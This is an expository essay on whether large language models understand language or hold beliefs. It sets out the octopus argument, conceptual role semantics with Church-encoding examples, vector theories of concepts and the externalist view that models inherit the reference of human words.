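# Do large language models understand and believe? The positive arguments and what they rest on

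## What is claimed when a model is said to understand or believe

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how text continues. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on these models. Users readily say that a chatbot understood a question, or that it believes Canberra is the capital of Australia. Philosophers, linguists and cognitive scientists disagree about whether such remarks can be literally true. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace much of the disagreement to assumptions about meaning, reference and representation. These assumptions often go unstated, and they determine what each author counts as evidence.

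Whether a model understands or believes matters to debates about AI safety and ethics. Chen, Grimm and colleagues note in *Machine understanding* that evidence about what machines understand informs claims about how intelligent and how safe they are. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) write in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that, on one prominent view, a being can be harmed if it has desires that may go unsatisfied. They also point out that people who fear AI systems will pursue goals at odds with human ones assume that those systems have goals.

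### Four claims

A person who says that a chatbot knows what it is talking about may be making any of four claims: that the model's outputs are meaningful; that its internal states represent things, meaning they stand for something and can be correct or incorrect about it; that it understands language; or that it has beliefs. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, observes that "having semantics" can mean any of the first three.

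Suppose a woman who knows no French has learned how French spelling maps onto French sounds. She reads aloud from a newspaper, *Le pont est fermé.* A French speaker who overhears her learns that the bridge is closed. The sentence she uttered has a meaning, and it is true or false depending on whether the bridge is closed. Yet she does not understand it, nothing in her mind stands for the bridge or its closure, and she has not come to believe that the bridge is closed. She does have many beliefs about other things, including the page in front of her. The sentence gets its meaning from the journalist who wrote it and from the conventions of French speakers.

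Among the remaining claims, too, one can be true when another is false. Someone who supposes for the sake of argument that the bridge is closed represents it as closed without believing that it is. Readers of novels understand many sentences they don't believe, and a dog may believe that its owner is at the door without understanding any sentences.

The easiest claim to support about language models is that their output is meaningful. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants rated how meaningful they found sentences by other participants and by OpenAI's GPT-5, and guessed whether a person or a model had written each one. Neither the ratings nor the guesses showed a statistically detectable difference. The comparison with the French reader is limited here, though, because she recites a sentence that somebody else composed with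 understanding, whereas a language model can compose sentences that nobody has written before, and something inside it must explain why they make sense.

Whether a model understands depends a good deal on the definition, and an author can affirm understanding on one definition and deny it on another with no change in the facts. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) define understanding an expression as recovering what the speaker intended to communicate with it. Søgaard requires less, only the comprehension of texts in their linguistic context. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) credits current models with "functional understanding" in bounded domains, meaning that they generalise systematically, learn from examples in a prompt and reason in several steps. It denies them human-like understanding because they have no body,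 do not keep learning as they run and lack a stable internal state of the right kind.

On any of these definitions, correct responses alone do not settle whether a model understands. In *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, Havlík (2023) imagines a program that draws "red circle on the sea" on request by choosing from three colours, three shapes and three backgrounds. It can produce 27 pictures and will get every one right, but hardly anyone would say that it understands the request, since it only needs to match the words against a menu. How a system arrives at its answers and the range of requests it can handle also matter.

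Goldstein and Levinstein say that on nearly every theory, beliefs and desires involve dispositions to act as well as internal representations. They argue that language models represent the world, and they find the evidence that models have such dispositions suggestive but inconclusive.

### How researchers answer

Surveys of researchers are also sensitive to wording. In May and June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) polled specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* Respondents split almost exactly in half on whether some model that learned only from text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". A respondent could agree that this was possible and still deny that any model of 2022 understood language.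 The scale had no neutral point. The 327 respondents in the target group made up about 5 percent of the active researchers the survey aimed to describe, and Americans were heavily over-represented.

Later surveys asked about knowledge and intelligence instead of understanding. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) asked philosophers and computer scientists whether language models know things. Of the philosophers, 54 percent said that current models do not and 11 percent said that they do. Of the computer scientists, 31 percent said that they do not and 34 percent said that they do. When asked whether such models could know things in theory, 24 percent of the philosophers and 55 percent of the computer scientists said yes. On the traditional analysis, knowing something entails believing it, so a philosopher who answers yes grants much more than that a model's output is meaningful. *Research Community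 Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) received complete answers from 303 researchers in several fields, 29 percent of whom regarded current systems as intelligent. Neither result updates the even split of 2022, because knowledge and intelligence are not the same as understanding, and both surveys are older than the models now in use.

### How a language model works

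The arguments turn on a few facts about the technology. Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. At this stage the embedding for *cat* is the same whatever words surround it. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, and in each layer a mechanism called attention adds to a token's list of numbers some information from the tokens before it. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention allows the numbers for *it* to take up information from *class*. At the end of the stack the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, given all the tokens so far:

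P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "The cat sat on the", the model assigns *mat* a higher probability than *aardvark*. To generate text, the program picks a token with a relatively high probability, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text.

A language model computes with two sets of numbers, its weights and its activations. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model processes any input. The activations are temporary values that the model computes as it processes a particular input, and they include the embeddings as each layer updates them. When Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models represent the world, they mean that activations refer to things and can be true or false.

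Training has two main stages. In pretraining, developers feed the model the beginning of an existing text, have it assign probabilities to possible next tokens, and adjust its weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. They may repeat this over trillions of words. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In posttraining, developers turn the base model into a usable chatbot by training it on examples of good conversation and then on ratings of its answers by people or other AI systems.

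Pretraining rewards plausible continuations and does not directly reward truth. Some sceptics conclude that a model only predicts the next word and therefore cannot reason or understand, a step Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. Sceptics who reason this way ignore posttraining and treat the objective that shaped a system as a complete account of what the system does. Millière and Buckner do not claim that the objective is irrelevant, since what a model learns from plausibly limits what it can represent. They argue that one has to examine the trained model to find out which capacities it has.

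### Probes and causal interventions

A model that gives *are* a higher probability than *is* after "The keys to the cabinet" gets the grammar right, even though the nearer noun is singular. Behaviour of this kind is weak evidence about how the model does it. The model's activations may encode that the subject is plural, or the model may have learned a shallower pattern in the training text that happens to favour the right verb.

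A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a given fact off a model's activations. To test for grammatical number, for example, they run many sentences through the model, record the activations, label each sentence as having a singular or plural subject, and train the probe on some of these examples. If the probe then classifies the rest correctly, the activations carry information about number. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives two cautions about this method. A powerful enough probe may learn to solve the task itself, in which case its success reflects what the probe can do more than what the model represents. The activations may also carry information that the model doesn't use.

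Causal interventions test whether a model uses the information found in its activations. Researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes as they predicted. They can erase a piece of information, copy in activations from a run on a different sentence, or push the activations in a direction that a probe has identified. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which erasing information about grammatical number impaired a model's ability to make verbs agree with their subjects, which is good evidence that the model relies on that information.

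Handling number agreement is still far from understanding what keys and cabinets are. Evidence from interventions is also scarce, as van Duijn and colleagues acknowledge, because the method requires access to a model's weights. Outside researchers have therefore worked mostly with small models and narrow tasks, while the developers of the most capable models publish studies of their own systems that others cannot easily repeat.

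### Meaning and reference

Suppose a probe finds a state that is present whenever a text concerns Venus, and an intervention shows that the model uses it. We could still ask what makes that state about the planet, rather than about the word "Venus" and the words that usually appear near it.

Philosophers approach the question through the distinction between sense and reference, which Gottlob Frege drew in 1892. Reference is the relation between a word, or an internal state, and the thing it picks out. Sense is an additional element of meaning, roughly the way in which an expression presents its object. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but a person could understand both expressions and still be surprised to learn that they name one object. If the meaning of an expression were simply the object it picks out, "the morning star is the evening star" would mean the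 same as "the morning star is the morning star", and there would have been nothing for astronomers to discover.

Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, draws on Frege and Bertrand Russell to narrow the dispute over understanding to the meaning of words and sentences. Søgaard makes a distinction related to Frege's but not identical to it. His "inferential semantics" concerns relations between pieces of language, and anyone who has it can infer "she bought a vehicle" from "she bought a car". His "referential semantics" concerns the relation between language and the world. A model might connect "the morning star" with dawn, brightness and the second planet from the sun, yet have no state that refers to Venus. Whether such a model would lack meaning or only reference is disputed. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, among others, hold that meaning lies largely in the relations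 among concepts.

### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller gave the best-known version of the sceptical position on language models. They use *form* for any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that e can be used to evoke. A second relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs each expression with its conventional meaning, which stays constant across contexts. Conventional meanings, too, must connect with the world, at least enough that one can test them for truth.

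1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside language.
2. The training data of a language model contain only form.
3. Form alone does not give a learner enough to work out the relation between form and anything outside language.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning from its training data, however much text they contain.

If understanding consists in getting from an expression to the intent behind it, such a model cannot understand language either.

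Bender and Koller use a story about an octopus to argue that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it is very good at statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to respond that way to similarly worded messages, and A is satisfied. But when A is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to offer. Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus's earlier messages made sense only because A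 made sense of them. GPT-2, a 2019 model, answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when they tried the bear question on it.

Their paper builds on two older ideas. In John Searle's Chinese room (1980), a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in fluent Chinese by following a rule book. Searle concludes that manipulating symbols is not enough to understand them. Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem (1990) is how symbols can mean anything if only other symbols explain them, as for someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese.

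Searle grants that the room behaves flawlessly, whereas Bender and Koller predict that a system that learns from form alone would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. This makes their argument easier to check than Searle's but also more vulnerable to counterevidence, since Millière and Buckner report that leading models now match or exceed human performance on benchmarks in graduate-level science and computer programming. Bender and Koller anticipated part of the difficulty. They wrote that if translation systems that learned only from separate texts in each language became as accurate as those that learn from paired translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless accurate translation does not require understanding. The same reply could be made about any task, but someone who made it every time would have a definition of meaning and no prediction to test.

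The success of current chatbots does not refute Bender and Koller's octopus argument outright, because the argument concerns systems trained only on text, which no longer describes many chatbots well. Bender and Koller always accepted that a system might learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from programs accompanied by tests that specify the right output. Many current models process images as well as text, and some run the code they write and receive the results. Van Duijn and colleagues judge that this weakens the octopus argument, but they note that the feedback reaches a model mostly as more text and changes its weights only if developers train on it afterwards. They know of no study that has tested whether acting in an environment changes a model's representations.

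The positive accounts mostly do not rely on images or actions. Some defenders deny that meaning has to be a relation to something outside language. Others accept that it does but argue that text carries more of that relation than Bender and Koller allow, either because patterns in text preserve the structure of the world or because people's use of the words already makes them refer to things.

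## Piantadosi and Hill: meaning comes from relations among concepts

The octopus in Bender and Koller's story knows a lot about how people use the word "coconut" but could not pick out a coconut on a beach. Bender and Koller conclude that it hasn't learned what the word means. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reply in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that it has learned part of the meaning, and that people are often in a similar position. Someone who has never heard of H₂O could not identify water by its chemical composition but still has a concept of water.

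Steven Piantadosi is a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Felix Hill wrote the paper while at the AI company DeepMind. In their view a concept gets its meaning largely from its conceptual role, the way it interacts with other concepts in a system's thinking. They argue that language models have probably acquired parts of the roles that human concepts play, though not all of them. In steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

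1. The meaning of a concept lies mainly in its conceptual role, which consists of relations between the internal state that carries the concept and the system's other internal states.
2. Reference is an aspect of conceptual role that some concepts have and others lack, so a concept can be meaningful without it.
3. People's conceptual roles shape what they write, so a learner can in principle recover some of those roles from text alone.
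4. Language models do well at tasks that call for the right relations among concepts, and the arrangement of their internal states increasingly resembles human data.
5. The best explanation is that their internal states stand in some of the relations that hold among human concepts.
6. So language models probably already have some of the meaning that human concepts have.

Step 3 matters because conceptual roles are in people's heads, so they too are outside language as Bender and Koller understand it. If text revealed nothing about these roles, a model trained on text could not learn them, just as it could not learn what coconuts look like.

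### Meaning without a referent

Piantadosi and Hill use several examples to argue against the idea that reference determines meaning. "Justice" and "wit" are meaningful words, but neither refers to anything a person could point to. There are no aphid-sized accordions, and perpetual motion machines are impossible, yet both phrases make sense. San Francisco has no king, but people can still reason that if it had one, he would live in the Presidio. A treaty stays in force after someone burns the paper, so "treaty" can't simply refer to the paper. Van Duijn and colleagues add *prime number* and *quark* as concepts that people do not get directly from perception.

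Their most developed example is the postage stamp. A typical stamp is a small piece of printed paper, but a country could issue stamps made of clear glass, too small to see, or larger than a house for very large packages. Intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Anyone who knows the word can recognise these as stamps without having thought of them before, so Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the concept can't depend on its referents. They suggest that a stamp is, very roughly, something you pay for and attach to a letter so that the post office will deliver it.

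A defender of reference can answer some of these cases more easily than others. They can reply that "perpetual motion machine" consists of words that do refer, to motion and to machines, and gets its meaning from theirs. The stamp example shows that nobody learns "stamp" by memorising samples or a picture, but the word could still refer to whatever people use to show that they have paid for delivery, including pheromones. Piantadosi and Hill come close to accepting this, since they hold that someone who has the right relations among concepts can work out what a word refers to. "Justice" is harder for the defender to explain, because it is hard to name a referent that would account for how people learn and use the word. But the dispute with Bender and Koller is about words like "coconut", and someone who agrees that "justice" has no referent can still think that "coconut" needs one.

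Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional aspect of a concept's role, relevant to some concepts and not to others, much as colour is. They reject the more radical idea, which they associate with Wittgenstein and Quine, that reference should play no part in a theory of meaning. The word "water" already had a meaning before chemists discovered that water is H₂O. The discovery enriched that meaning by connecting the concept of water to those of hydrogen and oxygen, and it even led chemists to revise what they took the word to refer to. Piantadosi and Hill think that a model trained only on text is in the position of people before the discovery, and that images or experience of acting in the world would enrich its concepts further.

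If meaning comes in degrees, the claim that language models have some of it is easier to defend but also less surprising. For Piantadosi and Hill, a model has important pieces of the role of "postage stamp" once it assigns high probability to people affixing stamps to letters to have them delivered. They don't say how much of a word's role a model must capture to have some of its meaning. A much cruder statistical model might therefore qualify for a few words, and a sceptic could accept this while denying that the model understands anything.

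### Roles and theories

Philosophers developed conceptual role theory long before language models existed. Piantadosi and Hill follow a version by Ned Block, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) connects their argument with Gilbert Harman's. Block's example is the equation f = m·a, which relates force, mass and acceleration without quite defining any of them. Most people can say very little about what forces and masses ultimately are, but their thoughts about f = m·a still have meaning.

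In *The Computational Origin of Representation*, Piantadosi (2020) quotes Block's recollection of his first physics course. Block never learned definitions of "energy" or "momentum" in terms he already knew. He learned how the new terms related to one another, how some of them related to old terms, and how to get the right numbers in answer to questions. This supports the idea that people can learn a group of concepts together, through the relations among them. But Block already knew what many other words meant, and he could presumably push a trolley and watch it speed up. A model that starts with nothing has no old terms to connect the new ones to, so the example shows how relations among concepts can extend a system of meanings, but not that they can start one.

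Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin made a related point about categories in 1985. "Prime numbers or apples" looks like an arbitrary collection. But suppose Wilma is a number theorist who grew up on an apple farm. The same things now form a sensible category, topics of conversation with Wilma. A small theory about Wilma connects numbers and apples, even though they resemble each other no more than before. Murphy and Medin concluded that people use whole theories, not just similarity, to organise categories.

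Conceptual roles can change together. When banks introduced credit cards, the concept of payment changed, and people knew at once that they could buy stamps with a card. Critics of conceptual role theory worry about how far such changes spread, because two people who differ in even one belief might then differ in all their concepts, a result called holism.

### Why training does not settle meaning

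Piantadosi and Hill argue that if meaning depends on the relations among a system's internal states, we cannot infer what the system means from its training data, architecture or objective. This gives them their own reason to reject what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, since knowing that a model learned to predict words does not reveal how its internal states relate to each other. Two models with the same architecture and objective could differ in these relations, so one has to examine the relations themselves to find out what a model means.

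Piantadosi illustrates the point in his 2020 paper with an alien's computer. Suppose we open it and find the pattern 11010. Read as an ordinary binary number, this is 26. Under the convention that most modern computers use for negative numbers, it is −6. An older convention, which makes a number negative by swapping its ones and zeros, gives −5, and one that uses the first digit as a minus sign gives −10. We can't tell from the pattern alone which reading is right. We would have to watch what the machine does with it when it adds and negates.

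By the same reasoning, a very large training set or a design that resembles the brain would not show that a model has the right relations. Piantadosi and Hill therefore cite evidence about models' internal states. By 2022 researchers had found that distances between a model's word representations matched human judgements of similarity, and that directions among them captured scales such as small to large or safe to dangerous. A model trained only on text had recovered much of the geometry of colour. Researchers had also aligned word representations from different languages and translated between them without being told which words corresponded, the kind of result that Bender and Koller had said might count against their view. In brain-imaging studies, the models with the most training data best accounted for human brain activity.

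### What text can reveal

Piantadosi and Hill argue that text carries information about conceptual roles because those roles helped to produce it. People write that they bought stamps and posted letters because of how they think about stamps and letters. Similarly, an astronomer can develop a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's position, since gravity produced the moon's movements. Piantadosi and Hill add that entailments between sentences often parallel connections between thoughts, so a model that captures how sentences relate may also capture how thoughts relate.

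They support this with an analogy from mathematics. In *Geometry from a Time Series* (1980), Norman Packard and colleagues showed that a record of a single quantity is sometimes enough to reconstruct the geometry of a system that varies in many dimensions. Floris Takens proved a theorem of this kind in 1981. For example, a pendulum's state at any moment consists of its position and its velocity. If we record only the position, we can't tell from one reading at the lowest point of the swing whether the pendulum is moving left or right, but we can if we also have the reading just before it. A series of positions therefore contains information about velocity that a single reading lacks. Piantadosi and Hill suggest that text is a low-dimensional record of how people use concepts, and that a learner might recover from it some of what it leaves out.

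The analogy is loose. Takens's theorem concerns a single system whose present state determines what it does next, but text comes from millions of people with different concepts and purposes, who respond to events they may never write about and tend to leave out what their readers can see for themselves. Even in the ideal case, a reconstruction recovers a pattern of change but not what changed. The charge in a simple electrical circuit can oscillate according to the same equation as a pendulum making small swings, so a learner could not tell from a perfect reconstruction which of them it had been studying.

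Piantadosi and Hill claim only that some properties of meaning could plausibly be inferred in this way, and that the theorems at least show how hard it is to guess what a learner can deduce from text. The second claim seems right, and it weakens any argument that text is obviously too poor a source of meaning. But the theorems don't estimate how much a learner can actually infer about conceptual roles from text.

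Their more concrete example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structure. Its training data included no zinc ions, but it often infers where one belongs and arranges the surrounding parts of the protein correctly, presumably because zinc affected the shapes of proteins in that data. A network can evidently learn about a cause that is absent from its data if the cause has left regular traces there. This supports step 3, although proteins follow the laws of chemistry far more strictly than writers follow any laws of thought.

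### Church encoding

Piantadosi and Hill use an example from logic to make the idea that interactions give a symbol its meaning more precise. AND means conjunction if it combines with TRUE and FALSE in the right way. Logical words suit the purpose because, as *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) points out, words such as "and" and "not" do not refer to things in the world.

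Church encoding, which takes its name from the logician Alonzo Church, is a technique for making one system mimic another. One can use it to build the symbols of logic out of functions that have nothing to do with logic. Here λx.λy.x stands for a function that takes two inputs, one after the other, and returns the first. To apply a function to an input, one writes the input after it. A standard encoding is:

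```
TRUE  = λx.λy.x
FALSE = λx.λy.y
AND   = λp.λq.p q p
```

TRUE returns the first of two inputs and FALSE returns the second. AND takes two inputs, p and q, and then applies p to q and p. To work out "true and false", one substitutes inputs step by step:

```
AND TRUE FALSE
= (λp.λq.p q p) TRUE FALSE
→ (λq.TRUE q TRUE) FALSE     (TRUE replaces p)
→ TRUE FALSE TRUE            (FALSE replaces q)
= (λx.λy.x) FALSE TRUE
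→ (λy.FALSE) TRUE            (FALSE replaces x)
→ FALSE                      (the function ignores TRUE)
```

This is the right answer, and the other three combinations also come out right. The function that returns the first of its two inputs counts as TRUE only because of how it behaves in combination with AND and FALSE. Piantadosi's 2020 paper uses a different encoding, in which a function that does the same thing stands for false.

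One can take the example a step further than Piantadosi and Hill do. Suppose we leave all three functions as they are and swap the labels, so that the function that returns its second input now counts as true:

| p returns | q returns | Result returns | If "first" means true | If "second" means true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | first | first | true and true = true | false or false = false |
| first | second | second | true and false = false | false or true = true |
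| second | first | second | false and true = false | true or false = true |
| second | second | second | false and false = false | true or true = true |

The function that meant "and" now works equally well as "or". The relations among these three functions don't determine which it means. Adding the rest of elementary logic would not help, because every law still holds if one swaps "true" with "false" and "and" with "or" throughout. Something else has to determine the meaning, such as a connection between TRUE and what the system is prepared to assert.

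In other cases, additional operations do remove the ambiguity. In *Why concepts are (probably) vectors*, Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues describe how a computer that has only whole numbers can represent fractions as pairs. It multiplies them by the rule (a, b) × (c, d) = (ac, bd), which treats both members of a pair alike, so (1, 2) could be a half or two. But the computer also adds pairs by the rule (a, b) + (c, d) = (ad + cb, bd), which gives (1, 2) + (1, 3) = (5, 6). This is correct if the pairs are a half, a third and five sixths. Reading the pairs upside down would turn it into the false claim that two plus three is six fifths. The more operations a symbol takes part in, the fewer meanings fit it. It is an open question whether the conceptual roles in a system as rich as human thought leave only one interpretation, and the answer bears directly on step 1.

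### From logic to neural networks

Piantadosi's 2020 paper applies the method to more than logic. He uses just two basic functions, S and K, which have no meaning beyond the way they rearrange their inputs:

```
K x y   → x
S x y z → (x z) (y z)
```

Combinations of S and K can express anything a computer can compute. Piantadosi wrote a program that takes a few facts, such as "the successor of winter is spring" and "the successor of spring is summer", and searches for a combination of S and K to stand for each word. The combinations must reproduce all the facts when applied to one another, and the program gives priority to those that run fastest.

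The resulting structures can go beyond the facts supplied. From the successor relation among the first few number words, the program found a structure that keeps producing new numbers without end. In another test, it received facts about two positive and two negative magnetic objects, without labels for the two kinds. When it then learned that a new object attracts one of the negatives, it gave the object the same structure as the positives, and so predicted how it would interact with everything else. Piantadosi thinks that a list of facts in a database has no such content, because content depends on what the symbols do to each other.

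Piantadosi connects this to neural networks by pointing out that a machine can carry out the rules for S and K if it can join two items into a pair, retrieve the first, and retrieve the rest. Paul Smolensky showed in 1990 how to implement these operations in a network that works with lists of numbers. So a neural network could in principle run S and K, and through them any system of conceptual roles that can be described precisely. Piantadosi and Hill propose that training adjusts a network's weights until its workings Church-encode the roles in some domain.

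That proposal goes well beyond what Piantadosi showed in 2020. He used an ordinary search program to find the combinations of S and K, starting from facts he had already put into symbolic form. He did not show that a network could find these combinations by learning, let alone by predicting text, and he listed neural search and inference among the work still to do. He also accepted that his theory did not explain how symbols connect with perception and action. His work makes it plausible that a network could have concepts whose meaning consists in their roles, but it gives no particular reason to think that a language model has such concepts.

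### Two kinds of intention

In 2021, Bender and three co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", arguing that the models string words together without intending anything by them. Piantadosi and Hill respond by distinguishing two senses of intention.

A speaker intends its words in the semantic sense if they come from an internal representation of their meaning. Language models turn text into internal states and internal states into text, and Piantadosi and Hill have argued that these states have conceptual roles. They conclude that a model's words carry the corresponding semantic intent. This is consistent with their view that architecture doesn't settle meaning, because they use the architecture only to show that the words come from internal states, and the roles of those states to determine what the words mean. But the argument depends on the case for conceptual roles, and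 it establishes only a thin kind of intention. A person who recites a sentence to test a microphone has its meaning in mind but isn't trying to communicate it, and Bender and Koller were concerned with what a speaker wants to communicate to somebody.

The pragmatic sense comes closer to this, since it concerns what a speaker is trying to achieve. Piantadosi and Hill think language models probably plan implicitly, by representing the current situation and evaluating the consequences of what they might say. They admit that this would be less explicit and sophisticated than human planning. Their evidence includes a 2021 study in which models updated representations of objects and situations as a text went on. This is relevant to whether models represent a situation, but it does not show that they evaluate the consequences of an utterance, because a system could keep track of objects and situations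 solely to predict the next word.

### What the argument takes for granted

The paper's evidence that models have the right internal relations comes partly from what they can do. In 2022 the largest models could write coherent stories, answer factual questions and solve quantitative reasoning problems. Piantadosi and Hill write that each of these abilities requires sensitivity to conceptual roles "in some way or another". They say it is an empirical question whether predicting text leads to such roles, and they think success on these tasks provides a promising but partial answer.

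This fits poorly with their own principle that only the relations among a model's internal states can settle what it means. If a model can reach the right answer in more than one way, its answers alone will not show which relations it has. Havlík's drawing program, which matches requests to a menu of 27 pictures, is an extreme example. No menu could cover everything people ask a chatbot, and success across a huge range of new questions is much better evidence than success on a few. But it still supports the weaker conclusion that something inside the model tracks the relevant relations well enough for the task, and a mix of partial methods might do that too.

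Evidence about geometry avoids this problem but has others. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Millière and Buckner note that conceptual role theory has traditionally required sensitivity to inference and to how concepts combine. Similarity alone does not meet that requirement. A model may place "hot" and "cold" close together because they appear in much the same contexts, but anyone who has the concepts knows that something hot is not cold. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* adds that two models can have similar geometries while responding to different properties of their input. A match between a model and human judgements might likewise have more than one explanation.

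Later research has examined representations more directly. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used a reverse dictionary task, which asks for the word that fits a description, to derive a model's representations of thousands of everyday objects. The study found that predicting language was enough to produce human-like conceptual representations. This finding is closer than good test performance to the evidence that Piantadosi and Hill's theory requires. To support step 5 fully, researchers would also have to show that the model uses these representations to draw the inferences that people draw.

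Another assumption is that text can convey enough of a human conceptual role to give a concept meaning. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) objects that human conceptual roles depend on perception, bodily action and social norms, so a system that copies the relations among concepts need not copy their meaning. Havlík similarly observes that theories that explain meaning through inference also need some links between language and the world, from the sight of a cat to "this is a cat", and from words to the actions they prompt. Piantadosi acknowledges in his 2020 paper that Block and Harman both discussed two-factor versions of the theory, in which a concept's role among other concepts is only one factor.

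Piantadosi and Hill can reply that these links to perception and action are further aspects of conceptual role, which models lack and which would enrich their concepts. That reply is reasonable if each aspect contributes some meaning independently of the rest. It fails if the other relations are meaningful only because of the links to perception and action, and the paper's only argument against that possibility is its examples of concepts without referents. *Avoiding Conflict* reports a related objection, that a system learning from occurrences of the word "cat" acquires at best a concept of the word. Being a cat entails being an animal, but the word "cat" does not entail the word "animal" in that way.

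### Concepts as vectors

In 2024 Piantadosi and six colleagues extended the approach into a general theory of human concepts. They propose that a concept is a vector, an ordered list of numbers that specifies a point in a space with thousands or even millions of dimensions. A vector gets its meaning only from its distances and angles to other vectors and from what the system does with it in a larger computation. A person might use the same vector to judge how similar two animals are, list their features or define a word.

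The proposal goes some way towards answering the complaint that similarity is not enough. Piantadosi and colleagues describe systems that store structured facts in vectors by simple arithmetic. To record that George Washington was born in Virginia, such a system assigns a long random vector to each and multiplies the two, number by number. It can then add a second product, for Lyndon Johnson and Texas, so that one vector holds both facts:

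y = (Virginia ⊙ Washington) + (Texas ⊙ Johnson)

Here ⊙ means multiplying two vectors number by number. Dividing y by Johnson's vector gives the vector for Texas plus a remainder that resembles none of the vectors in use, so the system can recover where Johnson was born. It can also represent lists, trees and logical formulas by combining such operations.

These systems show that vectors can hold organised facts as well as degrees of resemblance. But engineers design them for that purpose, often using random vectors that are almost unrelated to each other. In a language model, related words tend to have related vectors, and Piantadosi and colleagues list the conflict between these requirements as an unsolved problem. They also note that the models of the time had trouble with causal reasoning and combining concepts, and sometimes failed at a simple task while doing well on a slight variation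 of it.

On grounding, they suggest that models may learn representations that are easy to connect to the world, because the people who wrote the training text had concepts with such connections. They expect that training on images and on action in simulated environments could strengthen these connections. They are more cautious than Piantadosi and Hill were about Church encoding. They leave to further research how language models come to encode conceptual roles, "if they do at all".

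## Words that keep the reference human speakers gave them

Piantadosi and Hill argue that meaning does not require reference, but other philosophers argue that the octopus's word "coconut" may in fact refer to coconuts, because the octopus picked it up from people who used it to talk about them. They hold that a word can keep its reference as it passes from one user to the next, even if the new user knows almost nothing about what the word refers to. Their argument rests on externalism about reference, the view that a word's reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head.

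### Referring to what you cannot identify

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed externalism in the 1970s, arguing against the idea that a speaker refers to something by having information that singles it out. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, explain the point with a student called Luke, who has come across the mathematician Giuseppe Peano in just one sentence: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." In fact, Kurt Gödel proved this. Luke texts a friend that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. If "Peano" in his message referred to whoever fits Luke's information, it would refer to Gödel and the message would be true. But the message is a false claim about Peano. So Luke can refer to Peano even though the only substantial thing he believes about him is true of somebody else.

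Kripke explained such cases by the history of the name. Somebody names a person, other people pick up the name, and a chain of uses eventually reaches Luke. That chain starts with Peano, so Luke's word refers to Peano.

Putnam made a similar point about words for kinds of things. Many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points to an elm and says "This is a beech", she has made a mistake, so her word "beech" must refer to beeches. Putnam explains this partly by saying that she defers to experts about which trees the word refers to. He also imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets could have drawn all the same inferences about what they called "water", yet the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth.

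### How a model might inherit reference

Mandelkern and Linzen use these ideas against the argument that a model's words cannot refer because the model receives only strings of symbols. They reply that the strings have histories. If ants happen to trace the sentence about Peano in the sand, they have said nothing, because their pattern has no connection with Peano. A model that learned the name from the text Luke read does have a connection, because that text belongs to a history of people using "Peano" for Peano. That history can determine what the name refers to whether or not the model has any access to it, just as it does for Luke.

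This does not directly contradict Bender and Koller, who asked whether a system could learn from text how words relate to things. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether a model's words are related to things in that way. They also leave open whether the model itself refers to anything, as a speaker does.

They compare the model with Izzy, an imaginary man who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and sends his replies. If Izzy learned to write "Get me out of here!" and to discuss Peano, most people would presumably say he had joined their linguistic community and that his words referred to things he had never encountered. The comparison shows that isolation from the world need not prevent reference. It is less helpful for deciding whether a model can join a community, because Izzy is a human who wants to get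 out, and we readily credit him with intentions.

Mandelkern and Linzen regard whether models belong to our speech community as the central question, and they don't claim to have settled it. Models converse in fairly ordinary ways, which is some reason to think they belong. A user of "elm" may also have to draw certain inferences, such as that an elm is a tree, but connections between words are what a language model is best placed to learn.

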